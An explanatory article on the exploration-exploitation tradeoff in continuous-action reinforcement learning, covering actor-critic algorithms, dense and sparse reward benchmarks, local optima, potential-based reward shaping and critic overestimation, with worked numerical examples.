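# Exploration and exploitation in continuous-action reinforcement learning with dense rewards

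## What do exploring and exploiting mean when actions are continuous?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At the start, the agent does not know how its surroundings respond to its actions or which actions earn reward. At every step it can exploit, taking the action that looks best on current evidence, or explore, taking an action that may earn less reward now but will give it useful information. Murphy (2024) calls this choice the exploration-exploitation tradeoff in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field. Textbooks often introduce it with a row of slot machines, where the agent picks one lever from a short list. A robot's action, however, is a set of real numbers, one for each motor or joint, and it cannot be picked from a list because there is always another setting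 between any two.

### A robot learning to walk

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, trained the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk, without first training it in simulation. Learning took about two hours of experience, or 160,000 steps. The set-up includes all the basic concepts of the subject.

The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action. For the Minitaur, it consisted of the motor angles, measurements of the body's tilt and rotation, and the previous five observations and actions. The history was included because delays in the robot meant that a single reading did not determine what would happen next. Each action set a swing angle and an extension for each leg, eight numbers in all. After each action, the agent received a reward, a single number that rose with forward speed and fell when the robot moved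 jerkily, pitched steeply, or extended its front legs under its own body, as it tended to do.

The agent aims for a large sum of rewards over time rather than a large immediate reward. Most algorithms use a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With the common setting γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Murphy shows the effect of γ in a corridor of a few cells with a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 0, only the last move before the goal has any value. With γ = 1, a step towards the goal and a step away from it can have equal value, since the agent can always turn round later. With γ = 0.9, the shorter route has the higher value. Grigsby, Yoo and Qi (2021) observe in *Towards Automatic Actor-Critic Solutions to Continuous Control* that researchers usually train with γ = 0.99 but score the agent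 on the undiscounted sum, which makes γ more a setting of the learner than part of the task.

A policy, π, is the rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. For the Minitaur, this could be the value of swinging the left front leg forward now if the robot then walks as usual. If an agent had the action values of the best possible policy, it would not need to explore, because taking the highest-valued action in each state would be optimal. Real agents have only estimates of these values, which they build from the actions they have tried.

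### Too many actions to list

When there are only a few actions, choosing the greedy one is easy. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games, has one output for each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest output. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that this design fails in continuous control because the network would need infinitely many outputs. Exploring is also easy with only a few actions. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε, so it eventually tries every action.

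Dividing each joint's range into a few settings makes the list of actions finite again, but the list grows exponentially with the number of joints. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) calculate in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. Three settings per dimension would give 6,561 actions for the Minitaur, which has eight action dimensions, and about 10²⁹ for a simulated humanoid with 61. Such a grid is also too coarse for fine control, and it discards the information that neighbouring settings have similar effects.

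An agent with continuous actions cannot try them all and will rarely try the same one twice. It has to generalise, treating the outcome of one set of leg angles as evidence about nearby sets. A neural network that takes a state and an action as inputs and returns one value does this automatically. This greatly reduces the number of actions the agent needs to try when similar actions have similar consequences. When they do not, or when the network extends a trend to actions far from any in the data, the estimate can be badly wrong, and the value alone does not indicate that it is unreliable.

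Finding the best action is a separate difficulty. Even a perfect value function would leave the agent to search a continuous space at every step. Lillicrap and colleagues judged that search too slow to be practical with large networks, while Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it expensive although not impossible. The usual remedy is a second network, the actor, which takes the state and outputs an action directly. The network that estimates action values is then the critic. Training moves the actor's output μ(s) in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises:

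∇J ≈ average over states of [ ∇ₐQ(s,a) at a = μ(s) ] × [ ∇μ(s) ]

Here J is the expected return, and the gradients of J and μ are with respect to the actor's weights. The first bracket is how much the estimated value changes with a small change in each of the eight leg numbers, and the second is how much those numbers change with a small change in the weights. This replaces a new search at every step with gradual improvement throughout training. It also makes the search local, because the gradient at the current action doesn't show whether a distant action has a higher estimated value.

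For this kind of agent, exploiting means taking the actor's currently preferred action, and exploring means taking some other action. That other action might differ by a few degrees at one leg or belong to a different gait.

### One cycle of actor-critic learning

An on-policy algorithm improves its policy using data that the current policy has just collected. An off-policy algorithm separates the behaviour policy, which acts and collects data, from the target policy, which it learns, so it can reuse old experience. Off-policy actor-critic learning repeats four operations, given here as Lillicrap and colleagues formulated them.

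1. Act. The actor proposes μ(s) for the current state s, the agent adds random noise, and the robot executes the result, a.
2. Store. The agent observes the reward r and the next state s′, and puts the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer, a store that in their experiments held the latest million transitions.
3. Update the critic. The agent draws a random batch of old transitions (64 at a time for the tasks without camera images), computes for each the target y = r + γQ′(s′,a′), where a′ = μ′(s′) is the actor's choice in the next state, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between Q(s,a) and y.
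4. Update the actor. For the states in the batch, the agent shifts the actor's outputs uphill on the critic's estimate, by the formula above.

The primes on Q′ and μ′ denote target networks, which are copies of the critic and actor that move a thousandth of the way towards the originals at each step. Without these copies, every change to the critic would immediately change the target it is trained to match. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without target networks went very poorly in many of their tasks.

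Suppose the robot receives r = 0.5 and the target critic estimates the value of the next state and action as 40. The target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.1, so if the critic currently estimates 38, training will raise its estimate. Only the 0.5 in that target was observed, and the rest is another estimate. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, action values at γ = 0.99 can reach 100, so the observed reward may be a small share of the target even when every step gives a reward. The action a′ is the one the actor would now choose in s′, which may not be what the robot did there or anything it has ever done.

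Lillicrap and colleagues say an advantage of off-policy learning is that the designer can treat exploration separately from the learning algorithm. In the code, the designer can replace one behaviour policy with another without changing the update rules. The choice of behaviour policy still affects the results, though, because the critic learns only from the transitions that policy collects.

### Four base algorithms

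Four algorithms serve as the starting point for most of the exploration methods in this field.

Lillicrap and colleagues introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which uses the cycle above with a deterministic actor, one that gives a single action for each state. Its exploration noise is correlated in time, so successive disturbances tend to push in the same direction. This suits bodies with inertia.

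*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), which keeps the deterministic actor but trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target to counter overestimation. TD3 also updates the actor once for every two critic updates and adds a little noise to a′ in the target. It explores with Gaussian noise that is independent from step to step.

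SAC (soft actor-critic), the algorithm behind the walking Minitaur, has a stochastic actor. The actor network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the agent samples its action from that distribution. SAC maximises reward plus a bonus for policy entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, and adjusts the weight of the bonus automatically.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the only on-policy algorithm of the four. PPO collects a batch of experience with its current stochastic policy, makes several training passes over the batch, and then collects a new one. Its objective removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its value under the policy that collected the batch.

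The algorithms are old by machine learning standards, but researchers still build on them. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) changes how DDPG uses its replay buffer. *SACn* (2025) trains SAC with targets that include rewards from several steps, and *HypEMBER* (2026) uses TD3 to learn to control dynamical systems whose parameters vary.

### Dense rewards, sparse rewards and the benchmarks

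A dense reward varies in informative ways at most steps. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents a collection of simulated tasks, including one with a two-legged running cheetah. The cheetah's reward is its forward speed in metres per second divided by ten, limited to between 0 and 1. Speeding up from 2 to 3 metres per second raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.3, so almost any change of gait that alters the speed immediately changes the reward.

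A sparse reward comes only at rare events. In the same suite's pendulum task, the agent receives 1 when the pole is within 30° of vertical and 0 otherwise. The motor has only a sixth of the strength needed to lift the pole from rest at horizontal, so the agent must swing it back and forth several times before receiving any reward.

A reward can be frequent without being informative in this sense. In Mountain Car, which Hollenstein and colleagues use as an example, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each push brings a penalty that grows with the square of its force, and reaching the top brings a reward of 100. The car gets feedback whenever it pushes, but until it first reaches the top, all of that feedback favours standing still.

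Three families of benchmark supply most of the evidence on continuous control. MuJoCo is a physics engine, but "the MuJoCo tasks" usually means a set that OpenAI built on it for its Gym library, including HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. The locomotion tasks in this set reward forward speed and penalize large actions. Lillicrap and colleagues wrote similar MuJoCo tasks, which give feedback at every step, slightly penalize action, and penalize falling over. Where there is a fixed goal, the reward varies smoothly with distance. Returns in the Gym set differ widely in scale from task to task. The best results in the TD3 paper's comparison, all from TD3 itself, were about 9,637 on HalfCheetah, 3,564 on Hopper, and −3.6 on Reacher, an arm task.

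The Control Suite removed that inconvenience by keeping every reward between 0 and 1, with one exception outside the benchmark set, and making every episode 1,000 steps long, so returns run from 0 to 1,000. Most of its rewards come from a function that returns 1 inside a target range and, if the designer specifies a margin, falls off smoothly outside it. Leaving out the margin turns a dense reward into a sparse one, and the suite includes both versions of the task of swinging up a pole on a cart. An average over the suite can therefore mix dense and sparse tasks. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) lists catching a ball in a cup as sparse alongside dense cart-pole tasks, and the twelve tasks in *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) include both the ball-in-cup task and the pendulum.

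*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the hardest of the three. It has 12 locomotion and 15 manipulation tasks for a simulated humanoid with two dexterous hands. The agent sets 61 target joint positions 50 times a second. The rewards generally combine a dense part with sparse bonuses for completing subtasks. Only the kitchen task, where the robot opens a microwave door, moves a kettle and turns switches, has a purely sparse reward.

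### Two goals behind the word "balance"

Balancing exploration against exploitation can serve at least two goals, though researchers often speak as if there were only one. The first is to earn high reward during learning. Regret measures this as the total reward the agent loses while learning, relative to always acting optimally, so every poor exploratory action increases it. The second is to learn a good final policy from few samples. Murphy relates this goal to simple regret, which is the shortfall at the last step alone, and to pure exploration, where the agent may perform badly until the end as long as it learns.

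The first goal matters for a physical robot because, as Haarnoja and colleagues point out, too many falls will eventually damage the robot. Falls in a simulator do no damage, and only the number of steps is limited.

The ranking of algorithms can depend on whether the goal is high reward throughout training or high reward at the end. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games, which have discrete actions. Over the whole of training, PPO had the highest average reward in 30 games and ACER, which reuses stored experience, had the highest in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER had the highest in 28 games and PPO in 19.

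Continuous-control benchmarks mostly measure progress towards the second goal. Every 5,000 steps, Fujimoto and colleagues ran ten test episodes without exploration noise, and Haarnoja and colleagues tested SAC using the mean of its action distribution rather than random samples. The resulting learning curves show how quickly the policy improves but omit the reward the agent lost by exploring. Two methods whose noise-free policies improve at the same rate will get the same curve, even if one fell over far more often during training.

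## Why is exploration still needed when every step is rewarded?

An agent with a dense reward gets feedback on almost everything it does, but on some tasks it still needs to explore. On other tasks, it can simply keep the actions that score well and gradually adjust the ones that score badly. This approach can fail because each reward measures only the action taken, actions have delayed effects, and gradual adjustment finds only the nearest good solution.

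### Each reward measures one action

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer, but a reward doesn't show the agent what the right action was. If the Control Suite's cheetah runs at 3 metres per second, the agent receives 0.3, but it has to try a different leg movement to find out whether that would have produced 0.2 or 0.5.

Small variations partly solve this problem. If the agent varies the eight numbers for the Minitaur's legs a little from step to step, it can compare the results and estimate which changes raise the reward. But the comparisons cover only the actions it has tried and, through generalisation, similar ones. The agent's behaviour also determines what data it gets, whereas a supervised learner usually has the same examples however well it performs. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Exploration in Evolution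 Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent limits its training data if it greedily takes the most rewarding actions, and may never discover strategies that earn more reward.

### High reward now, low reward later

Suppose a legged robot can either lunge forward, which gives a reward of 1 but ends in a fall and no further reward, or take a steady stride, which gives 0.4 and can be repeated indefinitely. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the lunge has a return of 1, while striding forever has a return of 0.4/(1 − 0.99) = 40. A robot that chose the action with the higher immediate reward would therefore choose the worse one.

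The critic is meant to correct such rankings, but an action's value depends on what the policy does next. If the robot has not yet learned to keep its balance, the stride also ends in a fall, and its value under the current policy is only 0.4. The critic would then be correct to rank the lunge higher, even though the robot would earn more if it learned to walk. A single random stride would not reveal this. The robot has to try several unfamiliar actions in a row, some of which earn less than the lunge.

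A smooth reward for approaching a goal can cause the same difficulty. In *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) built a version of Mountain Car that penalizes the car at every step for its distance from the goal on the right. The penalty grows whenever the car backs up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

Conti and colleagues found an agent caught in this way in Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. The game's actions are discrete, but the delay works in the same way. They trained the agent with evolution strategies, a method that makes many copies of a policy network with slightly altered weights, scores each copy over a whole episode, and shifts the weights towards the copies that did better. The agent learned to dive to the bottom and shoot fish but never came up for air, and its median score stayed at 960.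 Surfacing interrupts the scoring but allows a much longer game. When the researchers gave equal weight to score and to behaving differently from earlier policies, the agent learned to surface and its median score rose to about 2,330.

### A reward with two peaks

Local optima arise even when nothing is delayed. Consider a task that lasts one step, in which the agent chooses a single number a and receives

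r(a) = 0.6·exp(−(a + 0.5)²/0.08) + exp(−(a − 0.6)²/0.08)

This reward has two peaks, one of height 0.6 at a = −0.5 and one of height 1 at a = 0.6. Between them it falls to about 0.035, near a = 0.03. Around either peak, any small change in action changes the reward, which gives a local search all the feedback it needs. Yet an agent at −0.5 loses reward by moving a little in either direction.

Suppose the policy is a Gaussian distribution centred on −0.5. Actions just above 0.4 already earn more reward than the lower peak, so the agent would learn that a higher reward is available by trying one. How often it tries one depends on the policy's standard deviation.

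| Centre of policy | Standard deviation | Chance of an action above 0.4 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | about 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.54 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.6% | 0.27 |
| 0.49 | 0.5 | 57% | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 98% | 0.89 |

If an agent's actions had a standard deviation of 0.1 and it acted 50 times a second, it would try an action above 0.4 about once in 5.6 billion years. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about one action in 28 would be above 0.4, but the agent's average reward would be half as large.

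A wider spread also smooths over the valley. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the policy's average reward rises continuously as its centre moves from −0.5 to about 0.49. An algorithm that improves the average reward of a stochastic policy, as PPO does, could therefore move gradually to the higher peak if the spread stayed wide. It would then have to narrow the policy to benefit, because the wide policy averages only 0.40 even at its best position, less than the narrow policy averages at the lower peak. But at −0.5, reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the average reward, so an agent that adjusts its spread by reward alone may stop exploring before it has moved.

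DDPG and TD3 may not move to a better action even after finding it, because the actor follows only the local slope of the critic's estimate. Even if noise took the agent to 0.6 and the critic learned both peaks perfectly, the slope at −0.5 would still be practically zero, so an actor centred there would stay there.

### Local optima in simulated bodies

The best-known example in continuous control comes from Irpan's (2018) essay on the failures of deep reinforcement learning. A HalfCheetah agent trained with Normalized Advantage Function, an early off-policy algorithm, learned to move forward while lying on its back. Irpan guesses that the agent first found that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, and then that a burst of force turned the fall into a flip, which earned slightly more. Once it was regularly landing on its back, pushing itself along was easier than learning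 to get up and run.

HalfCheetah's reward is dense because forward speed changes it at every step. If Irpan's account is right, each stage of learning improved on the one before, but the final gait was still worse than running upright. The evidence is one run and a plausible reconstruction, and it does not include a test of whether more exploration would have prevented this result.

Irpan describes a similar failure on Reacher, where the reward depends on an arm's distance from a target. The initial network happened to output nearly maximal forces, which set the arm spinning. The agent needed several well-chosen actions in a row to slow the arm down, and in that run it never found them.

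A run can fail without falling into a local optimum of the reward. On Gym's Pendulum task, Irpan judged the reward to have essentially one peak, with more reward the closer the pole came to vertical. Three of ten runs still failed, although all ten used the same settings except for the random seed. A video of a badly behaved agent is therefore not enough to tell whether the cause was a local optimum or unstable training.

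Conti and colleagues designed a task in which following the reward leads to a dead end. They placed a simulated humanoid in front of a three-sided enclosure and rewarded it for distance travelled forward. Walking straight ahead earned more reward at first but led into the enclosure, and the humanoid had to walk around it to get further. Evolution strategies got stuck inside in all ten runs, with a median score of 5.3. A version that ignored the reward and sought only final positions unlike earlier ones reached 16.5. The best version followed the reward until progress stalled, then gradually gave more weight to novelty, and reached 37.1.

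This reward is also dense, because any forward progress raises it. But going around the wall requires moving sideways, which adds no reward, or backward, which reduces it. Evolution strategies use only the total reward for each episode, and Conti and colleagues did not test an actor-critic algorithm. But rewarding forward progress at each step would not remove the trap, because those rewards would add up to the same distance.

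Another experiment removed the enclosure and used a reward based on the humanoid's movement in any direction, standing and energy use. Plain evolution strategies scored 8,098.5 and the novelty-only version 6,010.5, so exploration reduced performance here, although it was essential with the enclosure.

Continuous Mountain Car has a different kind of reward, which favours standing still until the car first reaches the top. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for *Mountain Car Continuous*, the penalty is 0.1a² per step, where a is the force, and an episode lasts at most 999 steps. A car that never pushes scores zero, which Hollenstein and colleagues identify as a local optimum. In their tests, purely random policies scored about −30. Reaching the goal adds 100, so even a car that pushed with a force of 1 at every step and arrived on the last one would finish slightly above zero.

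This reward is frequent but not dense, because the penalty is the same whether the car is gaining height or wasting energy. Griesbach and D'Eramo call such rewards exploration-adverse. They made dense, sparse and exploration-adverse versions of eight tasks and ran each algorithm 20 times on each version. SAC did surprisingly well on the pendulum with a sparse reward, but none of its runs reached the goal when they added action costs, even though the costs gave it more frequent feedback.

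Griesbach and D'Eramo also gave SAC a second policy that sought out large errors in the critic's predictions. This generally made little difference with dense rewards but a large difference with exploration-adverse rewards. Their results suggest that an informative reward removes much of the need for deliberate exploration on these tasks, although they do not rule out traps like the one Conti and colleagues built.

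### When would a dense reward be enough?

Designers often make rewards dense to reduce the need for exploration. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that applied researchers tend to put their knowledge of a task into the reward rather than use dedicated exploration methods. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong by changing which policy is best.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example of how a dense reward can favour behaviour that never reaches the goal. A bicycle moves along a row of positions, receiving −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. To help it, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by doing this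 forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm met the same problem in 1998 with a more realistic simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Circling was better under the reward these bicycles received, so they were not stuck in local optima, and more thorough exploration would only have made them more likely to start circling. The cheetah on its back was stuck in a local optimum, since running upright would have earned more under the reward it already had.

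The remedy for the bicycle is to charge as much for moving back as the agent gains by moving forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this idea general. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to every reward the term

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row (with γ = 1) add 3 to the reward for each forward move and subtract 3 from the reward for each backward move. Going forward and back now gives a total reward of −2, the same as before shaping.

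To see why this never changes the best policy, add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting them as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. (If episodes can end, the final state must have a potential of zero.) The agent cannot influence the state it starts from, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The same reasoning from any state s gives

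Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

for every policy. All actions in a state lose the same amount, and their order stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary in general. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other change can make the best policy a bad one, unless the designer knows something more about the task. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later characterised the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

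Among all possible potentials, one would remove the problem of delayed effects completely. Let V\*(s) be the optimal value function, the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s under the best possible policy, and let Q\*(s,a) be the corresponding action value. With Φ = V\*, the expected shaped reward for an action is

E[r + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)

The expected shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for every other action. An agent could therefore behave optimally by maximizing only the expected shaped reward on the next step. In the earlier example, the lunge would now receive a large penalty at once, because it moves the robot from a state with a value of at least 40 to one with a value of zero.

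Even with this ideal reward, an agent with continuous actions would still need some exploration. In the two-peak task the best value is 1, so shaping changes the reward from 0.6 to −0.4 at the lower peak and from 1 to 0 at the higher one. An agent that knew the designer had used V\* could conclude from −0.4 that a better action existed, but it would not know where. Shaping by a potential lowers every action value in a state by the same amount, so both peaks and the valley between them remain.

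Designers cannot supply V\* for most tasks because it depends on the best policy, which is what the agent is trying to find. For a walking robot, the designer would need to know how much reward the best gait could still collect from every combination of posture and speed, including stumbles and half-completed falls. Designers can make reasonable guesses in simpler cases. In Klassen's grid world, each move succeeds 80% of the time, so the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, is a fair estimate of the value. Distance alone is a much poorer guide to value for a robot that may be about to fall.

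### What can an imperfect hint do?

A poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it slower to find. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved this for Q-learning, an algorithm that in its basic form stores a separate value for each state and action: a learner with potential-based shaping makes exactly the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial values are higher by Φ(s). Shaping therefore works like an initial belief about how good each state is. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a goal to reach, search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and outcomes are deterministic.

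*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based terms with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, less than the theory might suggest. The clearer advantage was that the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale, so their weights needed less tuning.

A designer can also use an estimate of V\* more directly. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) introduced a setting, λ, that controls how much the agent relies on the estimate. At λ = 1, the agent solves the original problem and learns long-term consequences from its own experience. At λ = 0, the estimate supplies all of the long-term value, and the agent only has to choose the best action for the current step. Lower values of λ make the problem easier to learn but allow errors in the estimate to bias the policy. Potential-based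 shaping keeps the original discount factor, so it avoids this bias but leaves the agent with the original long horizon.

Gupta and colleagues asked how much an imperfect value estimate can reduce the need for exploration. They assume a hint Ṽ(s) that may underestimate the optimal value V\*(s) by at most a factor of β, so V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s). Their algorithm modifies UCBVI, which counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state and gives a bonus to rarely tried ones. It uses the hint to scale this bonus, rather than adding the hint to the reward, so unpromising states attract less exploration. It also caps each estimated state value at βṼ(s).

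This ceiling lets the agent rule out actions. Suppose the best value available from the current state is 10, and an action earns 0.5 and leads to a state whose hint is 2. If β = 2, that state is worth at most 4 and the action at most 4.5, so the agent will abandon the action after a limited number of visits. It will also stop visiting states it can reach only through such actions. If β = 5, the action's ceiling is 10.5, so the agent can't rule it out without exploring further.

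Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term in their bound on regret is

H · β · Ṽ_max · √(|S_remain| · |A| · T)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, T the number of episodes, Ṽ_max the largest hint, |A| the number of actions, and |S_remain| the number of states that the hint cannot exclude. The comparable bound without shaping contains H² in place of H · β · Ṽ_max, and it counts every state. A good hint can therefore greatly reduce the number of states the agent has to explore. Among the states that remain, the algorithm still needs its exploration bonus, and its guarantee does not apply to an agent that simply acts greedily on a shaped reward.

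Simulations in small mazes agreed with this. Gupta and colleagues made hints by multiplying the true value of each state by a random factor. The hints helped most when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could use them to rule out the other half. They helped much less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Errors with β of 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but very large errors slowed learning, especially where only a few routes led to the goal.

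These guarantees do not apply directly to robots. The analysis assumes the agent can count visits to each state and action, and the bound grows with |A|, which is infinite when actions are continuous. The hint also concerns only states, so it does not directly guide the search among possible joint torques within a state.

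## How do the value estimates of untried actions go wrong?

In any one state, an agent has tried only a few of the possible actions, but the critic assigns a value to all of them. Most of these values are extrapolations, and the actor moves towards actions whose estimated values are too high. The errors then enter the critic's training targets, and bootstrapping carries them back to earlier states.

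### Extrapolating from a few tried actions

Training fits the critic only at the state-action pairs in the replay buffer. Elsewhere, its output depends on how the network happens to continue the pattern. Suppose an agent facing the two-peak reward has tried only actions close to the lower peak, at a = −0.5, and its critic is a quadratic curve with the correct height and curvature there:

Q̂(a) = 0.6 − 7.5(a + 0.5)²

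A second agent has tried only the actions −0.7 and −0.5, which earned rewards of 0.36 and 0.6. Its critic is the straight line through those two points. Both critics are accurate near the data and badly wrong further away.

| Action | True reward | Quadratic critic | Linear critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.03 (valley) | 0.04 | −1.5 | 1.2 |
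| 0.6 (higher peak) | 1.0 | −8.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.14 | −16.3 | 2.4 |

The quadratic critic gives the first agent no reason to try the higher peak. The linear critic moves the second agent in the right direction, but an actor that kept increasing the critic's estimate would go past the peak to the largest action allowed. If that action were 1, the critic would predict 2.4, but the agent would receive 0.14.

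A neural network is more flexible than either curve, but its extrapolations also depend on how widely the tried actions are spread. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using a car that moves along a line and must stop at the centre. They divided its positions and actions into 500 settings each, which let them calculate the optimal values exactly, and trained a small network on those values. When the actions in the data varied by up to 0.5 on either side of the best one, on a scale from −1 to 1, the network learned the values well. When they varied by only 0.05, it gave nearly the same value to every action in a state. The training targets were exact, so bootstrapping cannot have caused this failure.

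Kim and colleagues found similarly flat values in critics trained by bootstrapping on expert data from Hopper. They also trained policies to choose the action such a critic rated highest. On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, the policies learned from expert data scored −4.1 on HalfCheetah, 1.8 on Hopper and −0.2 on Walker2d. Policies learned from an unfinished training run, whose data was varied but mostly worse, scored 52.8, 92.1 and 91.2 on the same tasks. These agents learned offline, from a fixed dataset. An agent that keeps acting usually has a more varied buffer, but if it adds little noise to a settled policy, its new data will cover a similarly narrow band of actions.

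A critic can have accurate values at the tried actions but the wrong slope between them, and the actor follows that slope. *Distributions as Actions* (2025) illustrates this with another two-peaked task, using a critic that takes the parameters of an action distribution as its input. Also training the critic at parameters other than those that generated the data gave it slopes that led the policy towards the high-value region.

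### Targets that contain untried actions

The critic's extrapolations can also make its values for tried actions inaccurate, because each training target contains the critic's value for a′, the current actor's choice in the next state. Suppose a robot was leaning to the left early in training, and its policy at the time stepped with the right leg. The buffer holds the result of that step. If the current actor would step with the left leg, the target for the action that led to the lean uses the estimated value of a left step, which the robot may never have tried from that posture.

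A large buffer does not necessarily solve this problem. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) points out that a buffer can cover both an old policy and a new one well but still contain no example of the new policy's action in a state that only the old policy visited.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting error extrapolation error. It comes from a mismatch between the state-action pairs in the data and those that the current policy would visit, and they trace it to three sources:

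- Absent data: the buffer contains too few pairs similar to (s′,a′), so the estimate there can be arbitrarily bad.
- Model bias: an action can have several outcomes, and the buffer holds too few of them to represent their true frequencies. If a step fails one time in ten and the buffer holds two successes, the critic learns from data in which the step never fails.
- Training mismatch: the buffer does contain the relevant pairs, but they are rare. Training draws transitions uniformly, so it fits the common pairs at the expense of the ones the current policy needs.

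The same researchers measured the consequences by training DDPG agents on Hopper from data that other agents had collected. One dataset held a million steps gathered with a lot of exploration noise, to cover many states and actions, yet the value estimates were very unstable. An agent trained on an expert's data soon preferred non-expert actions, whose values it overestimated, and failed to learn the task. In a third experiment, two agents learned at the same time from the same buffer, but only one acted in the environment. The other performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting agent remained stable. Both agents learned from the same data, so the amount and variety of data cannot explain the difference. The agents differed in how closely the data matched their own policies.

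More recent offline algorithms face the same problem. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that as a policy moves further from the data, the critic's targets rely on less familiar actions, which can make critic training brittle and then destabilise the actor.

### How maximising selects errors

Extrapolation can make a value estimate too high or too low, but choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select an overestimated one. Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 5, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 6.54, which is 1.54 above the true value. The average overestimate would be 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

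Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect in Q-learning, whose target uses the highest estimated value in the next state. For n equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, they proved that the highest estimate is too high by an average of

ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

which approaches ε as the number of actions grows. If the best action is so much better than the others that the errors cannot change the order, there is no overestimation on average. Thrun and Schwartz expected the problem to be severe in finely divided movement tasks, where many actions lead to about equally good places. Continuous control has this property too, since a slightly different torque usually has almost the same value. Errors at neighbouring torques also tend to be similar, however, so a thousand nearby actions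 do not provide a thousand independent errors.

The actor in DDPG does not compare all actions and take the maximum. It only takes small steps uphill, but Fujimoto and colleagues proved in the TD3 paper that this is enough to cause overestimation. Imagine two versions of the actor after one small step of equal length. One, π_critic, has followed the slope of the estimated values Q̂, and the other, π_true, has followed the slope of the true values Q. Averaging over states,

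Q̂(π_critic) ≥ Q̂(π_true) ≥ Q(π_true) ≥ Q(π_critic)

The first inequality holds because π_critic took the best small step according to the critic, and the last holds because π_true took the best small step according to the true values. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not underestimate the value of π_true on average. Together they imply that the critic overestimates the value of the actor it has just trained.

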